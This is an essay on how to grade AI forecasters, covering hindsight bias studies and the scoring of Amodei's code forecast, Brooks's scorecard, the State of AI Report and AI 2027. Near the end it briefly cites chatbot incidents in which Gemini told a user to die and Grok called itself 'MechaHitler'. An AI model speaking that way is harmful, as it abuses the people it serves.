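Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, who study how organizations make decisions, argued that a successful extreme forecast can even be a sign of poor judgment. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), they analyzed *Wall Street Journal* surveys from July 2002 to July 2005, in which about 50 economists forecast figures such as inflation and unemployment every six months. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the economists' average forecast. They then compared how often each economist had correctly predicted extreme outcomes with that economist's overall accuracy.

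The economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes were worse forecasters in general, and the one with the most successful extreme forecasts had the worst overall record. Results from two laboratory experiments fit the same pattern.

In an invented example, a company launches thousands of gadgets, which sell 100,000 units on average with a standard deviation of 20,000, so a gadget that sells more than 140,000 is a rare big hit. Before each launch, two analysts see the same market survey, whose errors also have a standard deviation of 20,000. One analyst uses the survey's figure as his forecast. The other knows that surveys are often wrong, so she forecasts halfway between the survey's figure and the 100,000 average. If sales and survey errors both follow a bell curve, hers is the best forecast possible from that survey.

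Out of 10,000 gadgets, about 230 will be big hits. The first analyst correctly predicts about 145 of them and the second only 14. People will remember the first analyst for predicting the hits, even though he also predicts about 640 big hits that never happen, compared with nine for the second analyst. His typical error is about 20,000 units, and hers is 14,000.

Anyone who judges the two analysts by their hits will choose the wrong one, who called more hits because he believes every survey, including the wildly wrong ones. Denrell and Fang could see this in real economists because they had all of the economists' forecasts, including the failures.

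### How far this applies to AI

The economists all answered the same questions on the same dates, and the survey kept their wrong predictions on record. AI pundits, by contrast, choose their own questions and may make only a handful of clear predictions in a year. With so few, someone compiling a track record can't easily check whether a pundit who got one dramatic prediction right is also wrong more often than others.

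The larger difference is that Denrell and Fang's argument works only if the average forecast is reasonably good. In the gadget example, the cautious analyst wins because the average gadget does sell 100,000 units, as she assumes. If tastes had changed and the average gadget now sold 140,000, her typical error would rise to about 24,000 units, while the other analyst's would still be 20,000. Todd found that nearly all the forecasters he scored underestimated 18 months of AI progress, which suggests that the average AI forecast may have been off in a similar way. Someone who predicted much faster progress than everyone else could then have been right because the consensus was too low.

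So the result probably applies best to a single dramatic forecast, such as the year an AI investment bubble will burst, because many people name years and somebody will be close. It applies less well to someone who has disagreed with the consensus in the same direction for years and repeatedly been closer to the truth, since they would have to be lucky every time.

Even a forecaster with a good record may have been right only about the general direction of AI progress. To find out whether the forecaster knows more than that, a compiler could look for questions that someone who always expects fast progress would have been wrong about, as Hinton was about radiologists.

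## How knowing the outcome changes the grading

A compiler who has collected every prediction in a body of text still has to grade them, usually after learning what happened. Psychologists have measured how much knowing the outcome changes people's judgment. Their studies mostly used wars, medical cases and presidential trips, but someone grading AI predictions faces the same problem.

### Judging a war after learning who won

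Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments on hindsight bias in 1975, in a paper later reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave students a 150-word account of an event they didn't know, along with four possible outcomes. One event was the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and its possible outcomes were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the war had ended, but each group got a different ending, so three of the four were false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the account.

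Students who got no ending put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57%. The chance of a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% among students who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in therapy, for 24 comparisons in all. In every one, people thought an outcome was more likely if they believed it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled.

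The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. On a seven-point scale of importance, students who thought the British had won rated this fact 5.8, and students who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Someone looking back at the AI of 2020 will probably also notice the signs that pointed to what happened next.

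Raising the estimate is sometimes reasonable. If someone draws two red balls and two blue ones from an urn whose mix he doesn't know, and the fifth ball is blue, he should conclude that blue was somewhat more likely than he had thought. People can learn about a war from its ending in the same way. So Fischhoff tested whether people could set the ending aside. He gave endings to 80 more students and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher. Another 94 students had to guess how students elsewhere, who didn't know the ending, had answered. Those who knew an ending themselves guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who didn't. This experiment is the closest of the three to grading an old forecast, because a grader also has to work out how things looked to people who didn't know the outcome.

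Other researchers have usually found a smaller effect than these numbers might suggest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and called the overall effect small, with a correlation of 0.17. That corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations, nearly the same as the 0.39 that Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) found by combining 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*. An effect of 0.39 means that about 65% of people who don't know the outcome consider it less likely than the average person who does. Both teams found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events, which are more like AI forecasts.

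Attempts to replicate the 1975 paper have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. A 2021 study of 890 people found a hindsight bias of 0.60 standard deviations, but studies from 2024 and 2025 did not find the bias. About a hundred studies support the bias, so it is very probably real, but we can't assume that it affects a particular grader to a particular degree.

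### What forecasters remember having said

The research review *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) divides the bias into three forms. In memory distortion, people misremember their own forecast ("I said it would happen"). In inevitability, they think the event was bound to happen. In foreseeability, they think they could have predicted it. Roese and Vohs say the evidence for separating these forms is still sparse, but the division is useful here because each form can affect a different part of a scorecard.

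Memory distortion matters when people, including the forecaster, rely on memory for what the forecaster said. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) studied this by asking Israeli students to give probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trip to China or the Soviet Union, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the Americans and Soviets agreeing to a joint space program. Between two weeks and several months later, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their probabilities, and then asked which of the events had happened.

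For events they thought had happened, about three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they thought had not happened, only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which could be due to chance. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that people may pay less attention when something doesn't happen.

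These errors would greatly improve a forecaster's Brier score if he were graded from memory. Suppose he puts 50% on each of 100 events and half of them happen. His actual score is 0.25. The lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the students' typical answers imply that he would remember saying about 73% for the events that happened and 39% for the others, which would give him a score of about 0.11. That figure is rough, because some of the points behind the lines are based on five or fewer answers.

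The original answer sheets also showed surprises that the students had forgotten. As far as they knew, about 10% of the events they had called impossible happened, as did 16% of the events they had given a 5% chance. But hardly any of the events they remembered as unlikely had happened. Writers at the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence cite this experiment and say that intelligence analysts, too, rarely seem very surprised by events.

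People also misremember what they expected of their own projects. Nir and Far's blog post *Hindsight Bias* describes a study of 705 founders of failed startups. Before the failure, 77.3% had expected success, but afterwards only 58% recalled expecting it.

People may also remember changing their minds earlier than they did. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which people watched or read about an event as it unfolded and kept estimating how it would end. Afterwards, they remembered the order in which their confidence had grown but thought it had grown sooner. The events lasted less than a minute, so the result may not apply to opinions that people form over years. If it does, someone who came to expect fast AI progress because of ChatGPT may sincerely remember expecting it before ChatGPT came out.

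The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, what had changed most since their last interview three years earlier. Amodei answered that AI had progressed about as he expected, give or take a year or two, though he wasn't sure he would have predicted the specific direction of code. He may be right, but checking would require going back to what he said three years earlier.

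### Reading vague words after the fact

If an outcome seems inevitable in hindsight, a grader may read a vague forecast as a description of it. None of the experiments above tested this, so it is only a plausible extension of them. However, Fischhoff's students did change their minds about which facts in an account mattered, and deciding what a vague word refers to is a similar judgment.

Amodei made a forecast with this problem on March 10, 2025, in a Council on Foreign Relations interview, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) quotes his words from Business Insider. He thought that "we will be there in three to six months", meaning a point "where AI is writing 90% of the code", and that in 12 months AI "may" be writing practically all of it.

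Nobody can grade Amodei's 12-month forecast, because he said "may". The other forecast has a number and a deadline, September 10, 2025, but he didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. His phrase "we are finding" suggests he meant Anthropic's code, but he was discussing what AI would do to programmers' jobs, which suggests he meant the whole industry's.

Ryan Greenblatt graded Amodei's forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety group. He chose the reading he thought most charitable to Amodei, which counted only code at Anthropic, and measured it by what engineers committed to the relevant repositories. Seven months after the forecast, he concluded that AI was not yet writing 90%. Amodei had by then claimed that the prediction was true within Anthropic, but when his interviewer pressed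 him, he said that it was true of many teams but not uniformly.

The best evidence from 2026 supports Greenblatt's view. In June, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its AI model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. Anthropic would surely have given a higher number if the share had passed 90%. So if Amodei meant Anthropic's merged code, his forecast had not come true by the deadline and probably still had not eight months later.

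The forecast was true of some engineers, who had reached 90% by then. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months. That period probably began after the deadline, though. Amodei also said "the code", which is an odd way to describe only the work of the engineers who use AI most.

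If Amodei meant the whole industry, the forecast missed by much more. About six months after he made it, journalists at The Information, a technology news site, asked Claude to grade it. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but those estimates are far below 90%. AI's share has probably risen since, but in his later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei claims only that AI is writing "most of the code at major AI companies". Other companies are probably behind those, so 90% across the industry is unlikely even in 2026.

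He could also have meant every line AI writes, including those engineers throw away. Nobody seems to publish that share, so the forecast can't be graded on this reading. The share is probably higher than AI's share of merged code, because AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody keeps.

A reader interested in jobs might care instead about how much of the useful work AI did. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, explains why counting lines of Anthropic's code could overstate this. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same job. If it uses exactly twice as many, writing 80% of the lines means doing 67% of the work. AI may also write code that nobody would have bothered to write before, and METR suggests such code might be worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. These are possibilities, not measurements, but they make a hit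 even less likely.

The prediction therefore missed its deadline under every interpretation for which there is a published company or industry figure. In 2026 it may not feel like a miss. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025, so the share passed 80% within about 15 months. Someone who has watched this happen may feel that Amodei was basically right and that "the code" obviously meant code at companies like his, while someone who mainly remembers exaggerated claims about AI may feel that it obviously meant all the code in the world.

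The Daring Fireball blogger expected to laugh at Amodei's March 2025 forecast a year later, and marked the date in his calendar. In March 2026 he wrote that Amodei wasn't exactly right, but was wrong only because his remarks were "too facile". That could be hindsight bias, but the blogger may also have learned how good the tools had become. Roese and Vohs think that what people learn from an outcome should guide their plans, but can mislead them when they judge what someone should have known earlier. The blogger's new view of AI is a fair reason to take Amodei's next forecast more seriously, but it doesn't change what Amodei said in March 2025 or when the six months ended.

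### Judging how hard the call was

A correct forecast shows more skill if it was hard to make, so some compilers also rate difficulty. Hindsight can distort these ratings, because a grader who thinks he could have predicted an event himself won't give anyone else much credit for predicting it.

When Arb Research graded the three science fiction writers' predictions for Karnofsky, it rated the difficulty of each from 1 to 5. A prediction rated 1 was already generally known, a 2 was expert consensus, a 3 was speculative but on trend, a 4 was above the trend or oddly detailed, and a 5 was "prescient", with no trend to go on.

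Arb made these ratings decades after the predictions. To decide whether Isaac Asimov was following a trend when he wrote in 1964 about life in 2014, the rater has to know which trends people saw in 1964. Trends that continued are easier to remember than trends that stopped. The rater's task is like that of Fischhoff's students who had to guess what uninformed students thought, except that the rater has known the outcome for years.

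Knowing the outcome could make a forecaster look either worse or better. Suppose a writer made 20 predictions that seemed far-fetched at the time, and ten came true. If hindsight leads the rater to mark four of those ten as merely on trend, the writer's hit rate on hard predictions falls from 50% to 38%, or 6 out of 16. But if the rater instead marks down four of the misses, because people don't usually call a wrong prediction prescient, the hit rate rises to 63%, or 10 out of 16.

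Only one of Asimov's wrong predictions was in the strictest group, which required a difficulty of at least 4. He may have been very good at hard predictions, or the raters may have been reluctant to rate a wrong prediction as hard. The ratings alone can't show which.

Karnofsky and Arb also disagreed about a prediction by Arthur C. Clarke. It was in the strictest group when Karnofsky drafted his essay, but its rating later dropped to 3. Karnofsky thought it was more impressive than any of Clarke's predictions still rated 4. The scale couldn't settle the disagreement because it includes no method for finding out what the trend was in Clarke's day.

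Karnofsky found many of Robert Heinlein's correct predictions too obvious to be worth much, such as the prediction that there would be no time travel. But he guessed that many people at the time would have disagreed with Heinlein's predictions that humanity would not die out and that wars would not end. Survival looks easy to predict to graders who already know that it happened. A 1950s survey asking whether people expected a nuclear war to end civilization would be better evidence of how obvious the prediction was than anybody's impression today.

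### What reduces the bias

Asking graders to ignore what they know barely helps, as Fischhoff's second experiment showed. Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. Roese and Vohs nevertheless think one method, "consider the opposite", has consistently worked. It has people explain how things could have turned out differently before they judge how likely the real outcome was.

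In a 1988 study that Roese and Vohs describe, doctors read about a patient's symptoms and several possible diagnoses, such as alcohol withdrawal and Alzheimer's disease, and then learned which one was correct. Doctors who also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some. The two reviews may not conflict, because Guilbault and colleagues averaged over many ways of reducing the bias, and the average could hide one good method among several useless ones. That average is still a reason not to expect too much from giving reasons for each diagnosis.

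Imagining alternative outcomes can also backfire. People who try to think of ten ways that things could have gone differently find it hard, and may take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened. Roese and Vohs recommend no more than two or three alternatives. Someone rating the difficulty of Amodei's forecast could write down two reasons why AI's share of the code might have stalled at 30%, such as that the models kept failing on large programs or that engineers didn't have time to check what the models wrote.

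Expert graders don't seem to solve the problem of hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people who knew the subject, but Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly, found no difference. Roese and Vohs think that expertise helps in fields with quick and clear feedback, such as chess and weather forecasting, but people who forecast AI years ahead don't get that kind of feedback.

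Grading soon after the deadline should help, because several studies found that hindsight bias grows with time. Roese and Vohs suggest the best time may be within hours of the event. Few compilers can grade that quickly, but those who graded Amodei in autumn 2025 at least couldn't be influenced by what AI was doing by the next spring.

A grader can look up the odds that people gave at the time instead of relying on memory. Fischhoff and Beyth's experiment is good evidence for doing this, because they could see the students' errors only by comparing what the students remembered with the original sheets. It also suggests that writing down odds helps forecasters little if they don't look at them again, because students who had stated their predictions did about as badly as 64 others who had never made any and had to reconstruct what they would have said.

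Recorded odds also help a grader judge how hard an event was to predict. Suppose forecasters in general gave an event a 30% chance, one forecaster gave it 70%, and it happened. Her Brier score is 0.09 and theirs is 0.49, so she beat them by 0.40. If hindsight doubles the odds a grader thinks they gave (from 3:7 to 6:7), as it roughly did for Fischhoff's students, he will think they said 46%, and her lead will fall to 0.20. A grader who has the real figure doesn't have to guess, though the studies above didn't test whether having it also makes his verdicts fairer in other ways. The figure wouldn't resolve ambiguous wording, such as whose code Amodei meant.

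## Annual lists that forecasters grade themselves

Some forecasters publish a list of predictions, usually once a year, and grade it themselves when the time is up. This solves some of the problems described so far. The forecaster settles the wording before anyone knows the outcome, and the list stays online, so nobody has to rely on memory. The failed predictions also stay next to the successful ones, so a critic can check the verdicts without searching through old podcasts.

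But the forecaster still chooses the predictions, decides which ones came true and works out the total. He can inflate his score by predicting things that were almost certain to happen, grading himself generously, or leaving some predictions out of the count.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and founder of several robot companies, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight on January 1, 2018. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) wrote that he had never changed the original wording, only the comments beside it. He thought his predictions had held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall.

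The State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months. Its authors grade them in the following edition and give a one-line reason for each verdict. They have graded 69 predictions so far, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partials and 23 as misses.

Marcus published 25 predictions for 2025 and sorted them by confidence. Near the end of the year, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. Kokotajlo and his co-writers filled their scenario *AI 2027* with figures and dates so that they could check it later, and they began grading it in February 2026.

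### Predictions that were easy to get right

Many of Marcus's high-confidence predictions were that something would stay the same. He said that unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors would each "continue to haunt generative AI". These were three of 17 predictions, but they would probably succeed or fail together. He also said that copyright lawsuits would continue, power consumption would rise, and AI would replace less than 10% of the work force, probably less than 5%. One reader commented that even 5% in a single year would be massive. Someone who knew little about AI but expected 2025 to resemble 2024 would have got most of these right.

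Predicting that a dramatic change won't happen is still informative when influential people expect it. Marcus, for example, predicted that there would be no artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI as capable as people across the board) in reply to Musk's forecast for the same year. But nearly the same prediction can become easier over time. Marcus put "no AGI" on his list for 2026 too, and called it a holdover that would no longer surprise many people.

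At least three other predictions for 2026 continue old ones. In 2025 he said nobody would release a humanoid robot remotely as capable as Rosie, the housekeeper in the cartoon *The Jetsons*, and in 2026 he said home robots would be "all demo and very little product". He predicted in both years that neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with older methods based on symbols and rules, would gain ground. He also said 2025 could well be the year when the valuations of big AI companies started to fall, and later predicted that people would remember it as the peak of the bubble. The prediction about hallucinations was already on his 2024 list. Repeating a prediction you still believe is reasonable, but being right about hallucinations five years in a row would be little better evidence of skill than being right once.

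Marcus ended his 2026 list by predicting that it would be less accurate than the previous year's. If many of the other predictions fail, this one will be a hit. The year isn't over, and he doesn't seem to have graded the list yet.

The State of AI Report says that most of its predictions are about unlikely events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing, and that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". So its 33 hits out of 69 can't be compared directly with Marcus's 16 out of 17.

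Their topics also differ in difficulty. Their predictions from 2018 to 2024, with half credit for partly correct ones, scored 75% on industry, 44% on hardware, and 38% each on investment and geopolitics. The 57 predictions they sorted by topic scored 60% overall, and would have scored 67% without hardware, investment and geopolitics. If they stopped predicting deals and trade disputes, their score would probably rise even if they got no better at forecasting.

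Brooks's date labels make some of his predictions easier to get right. He uses three: "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, and "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050. His tables have about three dozen "no earlier than" dates and ten "by" dates. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens before that year, so it still counts as a hit if the event happens decades later or never.

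For example, Brooks predicted that electric cars would make up 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. He was right, since their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, and even their best quarter reached only 10.5%. But "no earlier than 2022" would have been just as correct. He thinks 2027 was "probably wildly optimistic", but a "no earlier than" prediction isn't marked down for that. He also now thinks his dates of 2032 and 2036 for people living on Mars were much too early, yet he expects to check them off when the time comes "as having been not wrong".

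Brooks doesn't always use his "no earlier than" label as he defined it. He predicted that a robot able to get around almost any American home would be on sale no earlier than 2030, and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. In summer 2026 he said both predictions were in real danger because nobody had shown such a robot even in a lab. But by his definition, slow progress makes them more likely to be right. He was probably treating 2030 and 2035 as the years he expected the robots to arrive, which would be harder to predict correctly.

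Still, "no earlier than" was a sensible label in 2018, because Brooks was arguing with people who expected these technologies much sooner. He remembers some of them taking great offense at the prediction about electric cars. Readers can use predictions with this label to judge whether those people were too optimistic, but not whether Brooks knew when the technologies would arrive.

### Verdicts that favor the forecaster

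The State of AI Report's predictions score 48% overall if only full hits count, 57% if partial hits get half credit, and 67% if they get full credit. The choice of rule mattered less in earlier years, when only 8 of 59 predictions were partial hits. The latest year had two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so its score is 20%, 45% or 70% under the same three rules.

The forecasters define a partial as a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition, for example because the event was smaller than predicted or a different company was behind the trend. Strictly, a partial is a miss, because they write each prediction with a named event, a threshold and a deadline so that readers can check it. But a forecast of a $10 billion deal is closer to the truth if a $9 billion deal happens than if none does, and half credit is a reasonable way to reflect that.

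The line between a partial and a miss is harder to draw. When the forecasters explain what their misses have in common, they describe a prediction about AI on Apple's devices as "the right trend and the wrong protagonist". They define one kind of partial in almost the same way, so a grader could defend either verdict. They advise readers to treat partials with suspicion, and publish their reasons so that readers can disagree.

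They are stricter about deadlines than Kurzweil, who counted predictions that came true late as essentially correct. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019 and have not changed the grade, even though chips were at the center of American export controls by 2022.

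Brooks graded one of his predictions more generously. He had said that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as fulfilling this prediction, and says he was lucky with the 2023 date. But these models are a form of deep learning, so a strict grader could say that the prediction has not yet come true.

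In January 2025, Brooks also introduced a category he calls "hemming and hawing" for cases where something he said would take much longer seems to have happened, but not in the form people had been promised. He said that in such cases "I do want to claim accuracy in my predictions".

Brooks's main example is Waymo, the Google company that runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. When a car can't work out what to do, remote staff can give it instructions, and gig workers come out to close doors that passengers have left open. Brooks has good evidence that these people matter from a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when stationary Waymos blocked intersections where the traffic lights had gone dark. The company explained that its cars had sometimes sent requests for confirmation before crossing, and that so many came in at once that a backlog built up.

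Brooks has a point that the companies promised cars that drive themselves and delivered something less. But the category can only help him, because it applies only when he would otherwise look wrong. He also decides after the event which differences between the promise and the product are important enough to count. If he had written in 2018 that a car with remote human help would not count as driverless, there would be much less to argue about.

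In summer 2026, Brooks also graded seven predictions before their dates had come, some by about 18 months. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, gives his reasons for each. Six of the seven were "no earlier than" predictions, which can fail only before their date. By grading them early, he leaves out some of the time in which they could still go wrong. (He had already marked a "not in my lifetime" prediction about Hyperloop, a plan to move people through tubes at very high speed, as correct when the last companies working on it closed.)

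The seventh, that there would be suborbital tourist flights more than once a week by 2026, was wrong. Both companies that could have provided them have paused their flights, and he admits that he was too optimistic. Yet he introduces his spaceflight verdicts by saying that unexpected events guarantee that both of his predictions were correct.

One of Brooks's early verdicts was on his prediction that driverless taxis would be operating in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028. In 2018 he meant cars that need no human help, but he decided to count Waymo's, which made his prediction more likely to fail. He still expects to be right, because Waymo was in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to reach 50 in 2027 to prove him wrong. Relaxing the criterion was a good way to check the verdict, since it now holds under either meaning of "driverless".

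Brooks hasn't applied the relaxed criterion everywhere, though. He also predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a restricted area. He lists this prediction as open, but Waymo's service in San Francisco may already have proved it wrong, depending on whether its cars count as driverless and how strictly one reads "arbitrary".

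Brooks's future verdicts may depend even more on his own judgment. In 2025 he made five new predictions about the ten years to January 2036, including that the dexterity of humanoid robots will "remain pathetic compared to human hands". Most people would recognize pathetic dexterity in 2026, but if robots in 2036 can fold laundry and still can't tie shoelaces, Brooks will have to decide whether that counts as pathetic.

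### A scenario graded by its pace

Kokotajlo and his co-writers graded the figures in *AI 2027* by comparing each figure's actual pace of change with its pace in the scenario, rather than simply marking it right or wrong. A result of 1 means the figure is moving at the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, gives an overall pace of about 65% of the scenario's.

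This measure shows how far off a prediction was, which a count of hits and misses doesn't. In the scenario, OpenAI was earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025. The real figure was slightly higher, at about $20 billion. The scenario also had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year. The actual best score by then was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

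But 65% can sound better than it is. At that pace, something the scenario puts 12 months ahead would take about 18 months. It would count as a miss under the State of AI Report's rules, which require a prediction to come true on time. If every event in a forecast arrived half a year late, the forecast could have a pace of 65% and a hit rate of zero.

The authors chose a scoring method that lowered their score. Averaging all 15 individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%, but they preferred to average over categories first. Their reason was sensible, as 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they think is a weaker indicator of the pace of AI progress than direct measures of what AI can do.

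They also reported two results for one of their most important measures, the length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time. It was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their April 2025 model that matched the scenario's speed, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on their published graph, which contained an error. The first number might be more useful for judging the model, but the second is the fairer grade for what readers saw.

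AI Futures Project may have graded itself too harshly on its prediction of how much AI would speed up software research at AI companies, which it calls uplift. After it published the prediction, METR released a study in which programmers took longer when they could use AI tools, and AI Futures Project concluded that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high.

For example, the forecasters might first think that AI makes researchers 20% faster and predict that this will rise to 40%, then later decide that it rose from 0% to 20%. The speedup would have grown by as much as they predicted, but measured from their original starting point it wouldn't have grown at all. On the blog Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters explained that the uplift figure was very low, at 17%, mostly because they had changed their minds about the starting level.

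The scenario also makes many claims without numbers, and the authors concluded that most of these were on pace. They gave looser verdicts on these claims, such as "fairly accurate" and "broadly accurate", without a count. For example, they had predicted that AI coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. They doubted that this had become especially common, but thought "the spirit of the prediction" was correct because people were letting agents work more independently.

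They had also said that AI would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The forecasters called this a potential counterexample but weren't sure how far it counted, because users were partly responsible and a footnote in the scenario had excluded behavior that users provoked. They had at least written the footnote beforehand, whereas Brooks hadn't set his condition about remote operators in advance.

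They also acknowledged easy claims. They noted that one long passage, on how companies train a model to follow a written set of principles, was already true when they published, and that "as predictions go, this was an easy one".

The grade also doesn't measure how well the authors forecast AI, because the scenario was faster than some of them expected. It had AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027, but Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median estimate of 2030. AI progress could therefore be slower than in the scenario and still be close to what Lifland predicted.

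### Predictions left out of the count

Marcus's "16 out of 17" covers only his high-confidence predictions. His list had eight more, six of medium confidence and two of low confidence. He was open about counting only the first group, but a reader who remembers a 94% hit rate may think it applies to the whole list. His score on all 25 would be 64% if the other eight failed and 96% if they all came true. Some can't be graded at all, such as the prediction that 2025 "could well be" the year when valuations started to fall.

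He also didn't give a verdict for each prediction, so readers can't tell which of the 17 he thinks was wrong. He had been more forthcoming a year earlier, when he reviewed his older predictions and wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", who had put far more money into OpenAI than he expected.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) graded the *AI 2027* scenario again and put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, up from about 65%. The update explains that it removed some old predictions, including those about test scores in mid-2025, such as the disappointing one about SWE-bench Verified. It also removed predictions about computing power in late 2025, which had been mostly on pace, so the changes didn't all push the score up. Even so, the two results are not directly comparable, and part of the increase may not reflect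 faster progress.

Whether dropping old predictions is a fault depends on what the grade is for. The authors use it to adjust their forecasts of when AI will reach certain milestones, and recent evidence is more useful for that than a test score from the previous summer. Someone who wants to know how good the authors' predictions were needs the old ones too, because dropping predictions as they get old eventually removes every early mistake from the record.

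The August update also shows how tempting it is to change a measure that gives a bad result. The scenario's biggest error was its forecast of how important the public would think AI was. The survey chosen to measure this showed no increase. The authors kept the result but wondered if they should have chosen a better survey, because AI did seem much more prominent than a year before. They may be right, but they would have had less reason to look for faults in the survey if it had matched their forecast.

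They also called the scenario's section on mid-2026 "more of a miss", mainly because it described the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects, and they thought they would have heard if that had happened.

The grade could still change a lot. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) discussed a new METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. If METR's estimate is right, they wrote, the speedup from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. In February, that speedup had been the scenario's weakest area apart from public opinion. But the new result isn't final either, because METR's estimate covers only one company and is very uncertain.

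Forecasters can also leave a prediction out before they publish the list. In 2018 Brooks nearly included a prediction of when the price of Bitcoin would fall to $200. The price had just been above $14,000, which seemed insane to him, but he realized he knew nothing about the market and dropped the idea. He was right to drop it, but it means his record shows how well he predicts subjects he has chosen because he knows them. Readers know about the Bitcoin prediction only because he told them.

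The State of AI Report makes it easy to check that it hasn't dropped any predictions after publication, because anyone can download the full list. It reports 78 predictions since 2018, of which its authors have graded 69 and nine are still open.

### When the predictions are numbers

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog Planned Obsolescence, left herself much less to decide when she answered a survey in December 2024 from the forecasting group Sage about what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. The questions covered test scores, the risk levels OpenAI would assign to its models, public concern about AI, and the revenue of the leading AI companies. Sage chose the questions, so she couldn't pick easy ones, and it looked up the answers.

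Cotra was somewhat too optimistic about most of the test scores and far too pessimistic about revenue. She predicted that annualized revenue (December's revenue multiplied by 12) would rise from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached about $30.5 billion. She wrote that she had "completely bombed" the question.

Cotra realized that she had misread the question as asking for revenue over the whole of 2025, which did turn out to be close to $17 billion. A generous grader might have counted her forecast as correct on that basis. But she concluded that she must have reached her figure by multiplying the survey's 2024 number, which was also annualized, so comparing her forecast with $30.5 billion was fair.

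Her better excuse was that the 2024 revenue figure she started from may have been too low. A friend who had looked into it thought the real figure was about $6.4 billion. Had she started there and predicted the same growth, her forecast would have been about $24 billion, still too low but much closer. Numerical forecasts leave room for excuses like this, but they let readers calculate how much of the error each one explains. Other people who took the survey also underestimated revenue, by a factor of about two according to AI Futures Project.

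For 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours, with a range from 15 to about 40, for the longest coding task that AI would be able to complete half the time, as measured by METR. She also listed five things that AI probably would be able to do by the end of the year, such as organizing a child's birthday party, and five that it probably wouldn't, such as organizing a wedding for 100 guests. She was about 80% sure of each, so she expected to get four out of five right in each group. Where she couldn't test a task directly, she planned to rely on friends who understood what AI could do.

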